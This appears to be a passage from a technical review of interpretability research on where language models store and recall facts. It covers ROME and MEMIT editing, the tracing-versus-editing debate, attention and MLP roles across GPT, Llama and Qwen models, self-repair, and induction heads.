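$$W'k = Wk + s\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ reduces the edit's effect along directions that existing keys use heavily. Suppose $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so existing keys are typically ten times larger along the first axis than along the second. If $k_* = (1, 1)$, the key (1, 0) receives about 1% of the change that $k_*$ receives, and (0, 1) about 99%. If $C$ were the identity matrix, each would receive half.

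### Choosing the key and the value

To find $k_*$ for the Space Needle, the researchers give the model short random texts followed by the name, and average the layer's activations at the name's last token. To find $v_*$, they adjust the layer's output at that token by gradient descent until the model predicts "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".

The penalty is needed because the model computes the key at "Needle", before it processes the words that show whether the prompt is about the city, the height or the architect. The edited layer gives the same new output in all three cases, so $v_*$ has to encode Paris while preserving the rest of what the layer contributes about the Space Needle.

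### How well the edits worked

Meng and colleagues tested ROME at layer 18 on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for this purpose. One statement places the headquarters of Gazi University in Glasgow instead of Ankara. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and they repeated the test with paraphrased prompts. They also checked neighbouring facts, such as the headquarters of other organisations in Ankara, for which the true answer should remain more likely.

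| Method | Edit success | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

ROME was the only method whose edits carried over to paraphrases without much damage to neighbouring facts. Editing the knowledge neurons selected by Dai and colleagues' method barely worked, although in BERT it had produced the new answer about a third of the time.

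These scores only show which of two answers is more likely. After a ROME edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one by an average of 97.9 percentage points with the original wording, but by only 62.7 with paraphrases. The edit was therefore less complete than the 96.4% suggests.

Sometimes an edit also affected text that was not directly about the edited fact. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. But after an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, it wrongly described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the edits work in only one direction, and Niu and colleagues later cited this as a reason not to call them changes of knowledge.

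The researchers also tried ROME at other layers and tokens. Edits generalised best when made at the last subject token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest MLP effects. They took this agreement as evidence that they had correctly identified where and how the model stores facts.

### Spreading edits over several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to insert thousands of facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, divides each edit among several layers instead of making it in one. They tested it mainly on GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and used tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 for the edits.

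For each new fact, MEMIT first finds the vector that the residual stream at the last subject token should contain after layer 8. Layers 3 to 8 must together add the difference between this vector and the current one. MEMIT changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference, recalculates the remainder, and changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of it. It continues this way until layer 8 supplies all that is left. It must recalculate at each step because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next.

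Within each layer, MEMIT inserts all the facts together. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the new keys and the columns of $R$ the changes needed in their outputs. The change to the weights is

$$\Delta = R K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ plays the same role as $C$ in ROME, but its overall size now matters, because it sets how much weight the old associations get against the new ones. MEMIT doesn't force any output to be exact. It minimises the total error over old and new associations. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity matrix, MEMIT moves the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5).

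After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% for edit success, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on neighbouring facts, down from 83.5% before the edits. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row gave about 50% on all three measures, which is chance level because each measure compares two answers. ROME had worked well for up to 10 edits and began to deteriorate at 32.

MEMIT shows that several middle MLP layers can together hold many new associations, but not that the original facts were stored in those layers.

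### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Meng and his co-authors compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts, while *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at layers where tracing shows a large effect for that fact.

They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they restored the outputs of five MLP layers at a time and recorded the largest effect at any token, as a fraction of the total effect. Then they used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, from the first to the last, always starting again from the original model. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score:

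$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.5, because the edit has achieved half of the possible increase.

Tracing pointed to layers between 4 and 9 for some facts and to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 for many others, but editing layer 6 still worked. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero at most layers.

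Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict the rewrite score from the edited layer and the tracing effect. The layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the scores ($R^2 = 0.947$), and the tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6%. Together they accounted for 94.8%, so adding the tracing effect to the layer barely improved the prediction.

The result held with another dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and when tracing effects were measured only at the last subject token. It also held when the researchers located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. Even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, the tracing results raised $R^2$ by only 0.002, so the weak correlation does not seem to be due to facts being spread over many layers.

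### Making the edit resemble tracing

Inserting a false answer is a different task from recovering a true one, which could explain the mismatch. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, some closer to tracing. They used ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the correct answer is "Spain".

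| Task | Goal of the edit | Largest increase in $R^2$ from adding tracing results |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gave when the subject was noisy | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even with a noisy subject | 0.032 |

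Fact forcing resembles tracing most closely because both start with a noisy subject and aim for the true answer, but it has little practical use. Even for fact forcing, the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing result. The erasure figure is stronger evidence against localised storage, because knowing where a fact is stored should be especially useful for deleting it.

### Can the localisation claim survive?

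One reply is that rewrite scores varied too little for tracing to explain much. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation explained by the choice of layer must therefore come from the last layer, where ROME worked less well. If ROME can insert an answer almost anywhere, the scores could look much the same even if a fact were stored in one place.

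However, tracing also failed to predict the scores on paraphrases, where the choice of layer alone gave an $R^2$ of only 0.279 and adding the tracing results raised it to 0.303. So the near-perfect rewrite scores can't fully explain why tracing failed to predict editing success.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing finds where the model carries information about a fact, while editing finds where a change can alter the answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what five or ten other layers contribute. This is plausible because ROME chooses $v_*$ by searching for any output that produces the new answer, whatever the layer contributed before. Tracing could therefore correctly locate a fact even if an edit works equally well elsewhere.

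But if this reply is correct, a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the original fact. ROME's success at layer 18 is then no evidence that GPT-2 XL stores facts there, and the case for localisation depends on the tracing results and the freezing test.

Tracing may still help to choose a token. Hase and colleagues accept that ROME works better on average at the last subject token, as tracing suggests, though they note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence. They are also cautious about extending their conclusions to models larger than GPT-J or to knowledge that doesn't fit short English prompts.

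The best layer to edit depends on how the edit is measured. Hase and his co-authors found that editing later layers generally did less harm to the model's other knowledge of the subject, whereas editing earlier layers scored better on most of their other measures. When they included harm to other knowledge in the overall score, the differences between layers became smaller and the best results shifted slightly towards the middle.

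### Llama and Qwen models

Most of the evidence so far comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, September 2025) repeated the tracing experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained further. For each model, the researchers used 100 prompts that it answered correctly.

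In the GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had a large effect. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models based on them, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their factual associations in early attention layers.

Another of their tests does not fit this conclusion. They restored the clean state but held the output of either the attention or the MLP component at its corrupted value, much as in the freezing test. They did this at the layers where each component's effects were most concentrated, and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared:

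| Model | Loss with attention held at corrupted values | Loss with MLP held at corrupted values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the Qwen model depends on its MLP layers about as much as the Llama model does. Choe and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the test, arguing that information can bypass an attention layer. They therefore tried a stronger intervention, setting attention or MLP outputs to zero at the last subject token in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's 50 highest-ranked tokens were close in meaning to words in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Blocking the early MLP layers substantially reduced this count in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In the Qwen model and the DeepSeek model based on it, blocking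 early attention also reduced the count substantially.

This shows that early attention matters for recalling information about the subject in Qwen, but not that it stores facts, because early heads also combine the tokens of a name. The researchers repeated the restoration test with 100 single-token subjects, whose names need no combining, and the effect in Qwen remained. However, a head can also attend to the token it is processing and copy information from it. Restoring the head's clean output could therefore put the uncorrupted name back into the noisy run, which would help the model recall the fact wherever it is stored.

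The neuron that Yona and colleagues found for Obama is in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B, which is separate evidence that early MLP layers matter in Qwen. Even if early attention held the facts, the model would still need this neuron to reach them or pass them on.

Results also varied within model families. Blocking early attention in Llama-3.2-3B caused a clear drop, and early attention also contributed significantly in GPT-2 Large. The DeepSeek models mostly resembled the models they were based on, which suggests the pattern arises before the additional training. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP widths, numbers of attention heads, types of attention and vocabularies, but none of these explained the difference between families.

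### Facts in models with many experts

Many recent models lack the single MLP per layer that methods like ROME edit. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) studied two mixture-of-experts models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*. Almost every layer of these models has 128 experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each token.

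They asked each model the same factual questions in 12 to 42 languages and compared the experts it used when it was right with those it used when it was wrong, so they didn't need to add artificial noise. They excluded the first and last few layers and the experts that many questions relied on, and selected at most 25 experts per question.

Switching off the experts selected for a question, on average about 20 out of 5,760, made GLM-4.5-Air lose 48.0% of its correct answers. Switching off the experts selected for a different question made it lose only 7.3%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the losses were 35.5% and 7.4%. The selected experts were therefore much more specific to a question than a general set of fact-recalling components would be.

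They were also spread fairly evenly over the layers the researchers searched, with a slight concentration in the later middle layers of GLM-4.5-Air and no concentration in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The method works only for facts that a model recalls in some languages and not in others, so better-known facts may involve different experts or more backups. Bandarkar and colleagues also caution that the experts may help retrieve a fact without storing it.

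The layers most involved in recalling facts vary between models, so "middle-layer MLPs store facts" is too specific as a general claim. Tracing found the strongest MLP effects about a third of the way through GPT-2 XL and pointed to layers 3 to 8 of 28 in GPT-J, while the selected experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B weren't concentrated at any particular depth. The evidence that MLP layers are involved is much more consistent, since recall depended on them in every model family these studies tested, including Qwen, where early attention also seems to play a larger part. This evidence doesn't show whether the MLP weights store the fact itself or only help the model to find it.

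## How a stored fact reaches the answer

If the MLP layers at the subject supply a fact, something still has to carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed that route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completes correctly. One of their prompts is "Beats Music is owned by", and the answer is "Apple". In their account, recall takes three steps:

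1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at "Music", the last subject token, with information about the company.
2. Information about the relation reaches the final position, "by".
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at "by" extract "Apple" from the enriched vector at "Music".

### Cutting the route to the final position

Only attention moves information between positions, so the researchers could test the route by blocking it. They set the attention score between two positions to minus infinity in every head of a layer before the model turned scores into weights, which made the weight zero. Information could still pass between the two positions in a neighbouring layer, so they blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

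When the final position could not attend to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention from the final position to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops at earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the final position before the information about the subject, even when the prompt mentions the subject first.

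The 60% drop is partly an artefact of blocking the prompt's first token. GPT models depend heavily on that token, whatever it is, and when a prompt opens with the subject, blocking the subject blocks the first token too. With the first token left visible, the largest drop was 40%, but the two steps still came in the same order.

The researchers also blocked all the subject tokens except one. The model usually still made the same prediction if the last subject token stayed visible. If they blocked that token, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%, so most of the subject information that the final position uses comes from the last subject token.

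### What the subject vector contains

Geva and colleagues examined the vector at "Music" by multiplying it by the model's output matrix and taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attributes rate is the share of these tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after common words are removed. At the last subject token, it rose from layer to layer to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's original token vectors gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the model adds most of this information during processing.

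Most of the information about the subject's attributes comes from the MLP layers. Zeroing their output at the last subject token for ten early layers cut the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%. For Beats Music, one of the neurons that contributed most was in layer 20, and its value vector points towards "Technologies", "Apple" and "iPod". That neuron would be useful for many technology companies and does not encode which company owns which.

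The attributes rate is similarly limited because it measures whether words are related to the subject, not whether they are true of it. The list for each subject had over a thousand tokens on average. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The correct answer was usually not near the top either. Just before the attention heads extracted it, its average rank was about 1,000 in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens.

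### Heads that hold associations of their own

At the final position, attention moves the answer from rank 1,000 to rank 1. Geva and colleagues multiplied each layer's total attention output at that position by the output matrix and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the GPT-2 XL attention figure from 68.2% to 30.2%.

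A head could achieve this by selection alone, since it reads only part of each vector and could amplify, for example, the part that encodes countries. But some heads also have associations in their own weights. If $W_V$ and $W_O$ are a head's matrices, and $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the vectors for tokens $a$ and $b$, then

$$\text{score}(a \to b) = e_b \cdot W_O W_V\, e_a$$

measures how strongly the head promotes $b$ when it attends to $a$. The researchers looked at the cases in which attention had extracted the answer. In 30.2% of these in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the answer among its ten highest-scoring tokens for one of the subject's tokens. One such head maps "iPod" to "Apple".

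The calculation is approximate because it uses the original token vectors, whereas a real head receives enriched ones. Some of the mappings are more like educated guesses than facts about a subject. A head that maps "van" to "Dutch" and "Amsterdam" gives the right answer for the theologian Philippus van Limborch, but it would promote the same words for any name containing "van".

In GPT-2 XL these mappings were spread over 150 of the model's 1,200 heads. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts. Their weights encode hundreds of pairs, such as "Korean" and "Seoul" or "Finnish" and "Finland". These heads are reused for many subjects, so a reused component can still store specific facts.

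### Looking up an athlete's sport

The first step, in which MLP layers enrich the subject, is the one most likely to involve stored facts. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how neurons carry out this step. They gave Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", using the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

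As with "Space" and "Needle", early attention heads combine the parts of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn this combination into a vector from which a simple linear calculation can recover the sport. To study these layers in isolation, the researchers cut the circuit down to five MLP layers that take the sum of the name's token vectors as input. With the original model's weights, this small network still produced the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

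They had therefore isolated a working lookup table, but they could not break it into readable parts, such as neurons that each detect certain names and add the right sport, much like the invented "Space Needle" neuron. They could not trace the lookup to particular neurons or even to a single layer. The five layers also did not all do the same calculation, since disrupting the connections between them damaged the result.

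Nanda and his co-authors guess that there may be little more to find. An athlete's sport, like a country's capital, follows no general rule, so the network only has to tell the names apart. It could give each name an arbitrary code and then attach a sport to each code. The codes would work well but mean nothing to a person studying them. The researchers recommend treating the early layers as a table that converts names into meaningful vectors, and studying those vectors instead of how the table works internally.

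The athlete study's failure to find readable neurons doesn't prove that none exist, and the study covered only one type of fact in one model. The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B suggest that some famous names have a single influential neuron. But after the athlete study, researchers can no longer assume, as much of the earlier work did, that finding the weights that perform a lookup will let them identify which weight holds which fact.

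### Partial answers that add up

The third step is also more complicated than a head retrieving the right answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. It found that several components each promote a range of answers, and that the model picks the correct one because more than one component promotes it.

Their method, direct logit attribution, multiplies a component's output at the final position by the output matrix, which gives the component's contribution to the score of each possible answer. A head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could split its contribution into a part from the subject and a part from the relation. They called a head a subject head if the subject part was on average more than ten times the relation part, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head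 otherwise.

For "The Colosseum is in the country of", subject heads promote things connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads promote countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain", with little regard to the subject. With invented scores, the addition looks like this:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

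If these were the only three candidates, either group of heads alone would give "Italy" a probability of 47%, tied with one wrong answer. The two groups together would give it 79%.

The model's actual rankings show traces of both lists. When asked for the country of the Eiffel Tower, it ranked "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. Subject heads also fire when their information is irrelevant. One still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Another, which usually extracts countries, responds to Michael Jordan with "Jordan" and "Nile".

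Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, excluding components that worked against the answer. The MLP figure covers only what these layers add at the final position, where they mostly raise the scores of all answers of the right type. It excludes what they add earlier to the subject's vector, which affects the answer through the heads. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the types of head are somewhat arbitrary.

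A head that takes its information from the relation's tokens can still receive information about the subject. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, one head attended only to the relation but still promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the name, the head promoted the same sports for everyone. An earlier head had evidently copied the athlete's sport to the word "sport", where the later head read it.

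Some of these heads are specific to a kind of fact. In Pythia 2.8B, one subject head extracts basketball but no other sport, while another extracts countries together with their cities and currencies. One relation head, however, is important for questions about both sports and countries.

### Relations that depend on fewer heads

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for such specificity in three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model. They gave each model a sentence with two names blanked out, so that it had the whole context, and asked it to fill in the blanks. Just before it produced the second name, they recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream. They then trained linear probes on these contributions to identify the relation between the two names.

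With five relations to choose from and five training examples of each, probes that kept the attention heads separate were right about 91% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 87% for probes that used the combined attention output. With all 16 relations in the dataset, results varied widely between relations. The F1 score was 99% for the constellation a star belongs to and 40% for the vague relation "part of".

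Precision was higher for relations with fewer possible answers, and when fewer heads accounted for 95% of the evidence the probe used. Popovič and Färber conclude that the features of more specific relations are concentrated in individual heads.

This is suggestive, but the concentration is a property of the trained probe. A probe that finds a few clear signals can ignore the rest, even if the model uses many more heads. The reported correlations are also between each measure and precision, and two measures that both correlate with a third need not correlate with each other. An ablation would be a more direct test. If the model relies on only a few heads for the constellation relation, removing them should damage answers about constellations far more than removing the same number of heads damages answers about what is part of what.

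### Finding the layers that a fact needs

Heads can only extract what earlier layers have put into the subject's vector. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tried to find which layers must process the subject before the model can give a particular answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts that it answered correctly.

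Their first operation, *lock*, finds the layer at which processing of the subject can stop. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they copy the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all the layers above it, so that the vectors stop changing. In this example, layer 9 is the earliest layer at which they can do this and the model still answers "German".

The second operation, *isolate*, tests which layers up to that point are needed for the answer. It uses a second prompt with a different answer, here "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". A candidate path is a list of layers. The first receives Merkel's original token vectors, and each later one receives the output of the layer before it on the path. Every skipped layer receives the vectors for Bill Gates instead. If the model still answers "German", the answer did not depend on Merkel's information in the skipped layers.

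The search always tries the longest jump first. In the example, feeding Merkel's token vectors straight into layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so that jump fails. Feeding them into layer 4 works. The search then starts from the output of layer 4 and can jump to layer 8. It continues until the model can give the answer without any more processing of the name.

To find an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues remove the upper limit set by the first operation, so the path can end at any depth. The search then tends to jump much further ahead.

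| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average length of the primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average final layer, primary path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average final layer, alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

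The path lengths include the embedding layer, which looks up the original token vectors, and layer numbers start from zero. A typical fact in Llama therefore needs about five layers of processing, and no single layer retrieves it. The word "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen better than Llama, where two-thirds of the primary paths skip no layers.

These paths end much earlier than the attributes rate suggests, since that rate was still rising in the upper layers of GPT-2 XL. The two results come from different models and different measurements. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying an early vector by the output matrix is a poor way to read it, so a vector may contain the answer in a form that later heads can use long before the answer appears among its top tokens.

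The final vector on a path is often not enough by itself to produce the correct answer. When the researchers inserted it into all the later layers and gave the earlier ones Bill Gates's vectors, the correct answer did not appear for 44.5% of the primary paths in Llama and 56% in Qwen. Information about the subject had evidently reached later words in the prompt from intermediate layers, so the model does not simply assemble the fact at the name and then send it on.

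The experiment can't settle the dispute over Choe and colleagues' claim that attention layers also store facts in Qwen models, because each path is made of whole layers.

### Are the alternative paths real?

The method may affect where some alternative paths end. When the researchers repeated the search without Bill Gates's vectors, filling the skipped layers with the most recent vector on the path, the primary paths barely changed, but the alternative paths in Llama ended almost four layers later, at layer 17.7 on average. The researchers suggest that the conflicting information had forced the model to compute the answer earlier.

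There is other evidence that different layers can do equivalent work. For about a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of the primary path to the end of the alternative one still gave the right answer. The search probably misses many paths because it is greedy, taking the longest jump available without trying every combination.

But all these paths come from models with altered activations. Hochman and colleagues caution that the deeper layers may not play this role in a normal run, and that the alternative paths could be leftovers from training. The 80% figure measures how often another set of layers can produce the answer when the usual one lacks the necessary information, so it doesn't show that the model normally retrieves the fact twice.

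They also propose an explanation for Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing does not predict where an edit will work. If recalling a fact takes several transformations, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary one, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. This explanation is harder to reconcile with ROME's success at almost every layer of GPT-J, including late ones, where the subject's vector should already contain the answer.

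Their main experiments include no edits, so the explanation remains untested. A direct test would edit the same fact at layers on its path and at layers the path skips. If the explanation is right, edits at layers on the path should work better.

### Self-repair

A model can keep working after damage through alternative paths or through self-repair, in which intact components change their output when a researcher ablates another component. Hochman and colleagues cite Wang and others on "backup heads", which take over a job only when the heads that normally do it fail. They also cite McGrath and others, who found self-repair in factual recall and named it the hydra effect.

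Self-repair distorts ablation results. Let $c$ be what a component adds to the score of the correct answer, and let $r$ be the extra amount that later components add once it is gone. The score then falls by

$$c - r$$

If a head contributes 3 points and later heads make up 2 of them when it is ablated, the measured loss is 1. Taking that loss as the head's contribution would underestimate it by two-thirds. If the later heads made up all 3 points, the ablated head would appear to do nothing.

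In ordinary redundancy, by contrast, the other components' output stays the same after the ablation, and the answer survives because they already contributed enough to produce it. An ablation can also overstate a component's own contribution. If later components depend on the ablated one, as they did with the German neuron in Pythia, $r$ is negative and the answer's score falls by more than the component itself added.

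Chughtai and colleagues avoided the problem by removing only a component's direct contribution to the final scores. Later components still received that component's normal output, so they did not compensate for the removal. For questions about which country a landmark is in, the loss before any removal was 0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 60% for the right answer. Removing the subject heads' direct contribution reduced that probability to about 17%, and removing the relation heads' direct contribution reduced it to about 2%. For questions about sports, removing the subject heads' direct contribution raised the loss by only 17%, so the relative importance of the two kinds of head depends on the type of fact.

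This procedure, however, misses any effect a component has through later components. It would show almost no effect for an early MLP layer that supplies "Italy" to the Colosseum's vector, since that layer acts through the heads. To test such a layer, a researcher has to let the later components respond and then ablate the likely backups as well.

### What "stored in a component" can still mean

A model that names Apple as the owner of Beats Music must connect the two somewhere in its weights. A component stores part of that connection if its own weights turn a representation of the subject into something closer to the answer. The head that maps "iPod" to "Apple" does this, but a head that passes on whatever country is already in a vector does not, no matter how much the answer depends on that head.

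By this definition, the five MLP layers in the athlete study store the athletes' sports, because they take in names and output sports with no other weights in between. The five layers fit the definition together, but the researchers found no single neuron that does. An MLP layer in the middle of one of Hochman's paths may also fit it, or may only convert the subject's vector into a form that the next layer can use.

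The claim that a component is the only place where a model stores a fact is much stronger. To support it, a researcher would have to show that the fact can't be recovered once the component is removed, even when other layers and heads can take over. None of these studies shows this for an individual neuron, head or layer. The difference matters to anyone who wants to delete a fact, because a model that no longer gives the answer by its usual path might still produce it by another.

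Some facts may have no component specific to them. Neither the subject heads nor the relation heads single out "Italy" by themselves, so a search for such a component could fail even if it examined every head and neuron involved.

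## Induction heads and other heads used in many tasks

An induction head continues the sequence "A B … A" with B, whatever A and B are. It relies on another head in an earlier layer. Unlike the GPT-2 XL head that maps "iPod" to "Apple", it has no specific pairs built into its weights.

### How two heads copy a continuation

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. For simplicity, we can treat "Dursley" as one token. The mechanism that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe has two steps:

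1. At "Dursley", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds information about "Mrs" to the residual stream. The vector there now represents "Dursley" and also the fact that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head searches for earlier positions that "Mrs" came before. It finds "Dursley", attends to it and raises its score.

Let $x_j$ be the vector for the token at position $j$, and let $P$ be the matrix that the previous-token head applies to the token it copies. The induction head at position $i$ compares its query with what the earlier head wrote at position $j$:

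$$m_{ij} = (W_Q\, x_i) \cdot (W_K P\, x_{j-1})$$

Training only has to make this match large when $x_i$ and $x_{j-1}$ are the same token. Suppose the match is 10 at "Dursley" and 0 at 49 other positions. The model exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by their sum, so "Dursley" receives 99.8% of the attention. The match at "Dursley" depends almost entirely on the token before it.

An induction head doesn't need separate weights for "Mrs" because both sides of this comparison come from the text, whereas the French neuron has a fixed key. The copying step is also general, because the head makes whichever word it attends to more likely to be predicted next.

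Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour when a random sequence repeats. These heads attend to the token that followed the current token the first time and promote it as the next token. They can also do this when it gives the wrong answer. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The model became worse at predicting that first "Potter" once induction heads had formed during training.

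Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, looked for this link in the weights by measuring how much the directions one head writes to overlap with the directions a later head uses to compute its keys. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, the two strongest previous-token heads overlapped strongly with the strongest induction head but not with the second strongest. In GPT-2 Small, previous-token heads also overlapped strongly with induction heads, but one previous-token head, head 11 in layer 4, overlapped strongly with many other heads too. Much of the network may therefore use this head's output, although overlap between weights shows only that this is possible.

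### Copying rare and common words

If the mechanism works for any A and B, a model should copy rare words with the same components as common ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five Pythia models. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers grouped words into four sets by how often they occur in Pythia's training text, and made a fifth set by mixing all four.

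They searched for circuits with ACDC, an automated procedure that removes connections between components one at a time if doing so hardly changes the model's output. Three searches for each set of words in each model gave 75 circuits. These circuits look specialised at first, because only 15.4% of the connections in the 1.4B model appeared for all five sets of words.

However, repeated searches with words of the same frequency gave circuits that were almost as different from each other. The table shows the connections that two circuits share, as a fraction of all the connections in either. The researchers also added the connections found for only one set of words to those common to all five sets, and measured how much accuracy improved.

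| Model | Overlap, same set | Overlap, different sets | Gain on the same set (points) | Gain on other sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped the models copy common words almost as much. The models have several routes that can perform the same task, and small differences in the input can determine which ones ACDC keeps. The small remaining advantage on the original set disappeared when the researchers zeroed the activations on all other connections instead of replacing them with activations from another prompt. But zeroing left the three largest models almost unable to copy, so this check could hardly have detected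 an advantage.

The connections found for at least three of the five sets form a shared core. The connections common to all five sets were less accurate than a full circuit, and in every model above 70M parameters, the shared core closed at least 99% of that gap.

Previous-token heads were over-represented among the heads with connections common to all five sets, with odds ratios from 3.7 to 14.4. For example, if 8 of 10 previous-token heads were in this group (odds of 4 to 1) and 40 of 80 other heads were (odds of 1 to 1), the odds ratio would be 4. Heads that the researchers labelled as induction heads were over-represented in this group in the three largest models. When the researchers instead identified induction heads by their attention from the end of the prompt to the answer, these heads were over-represented in every model above 70M parameters.

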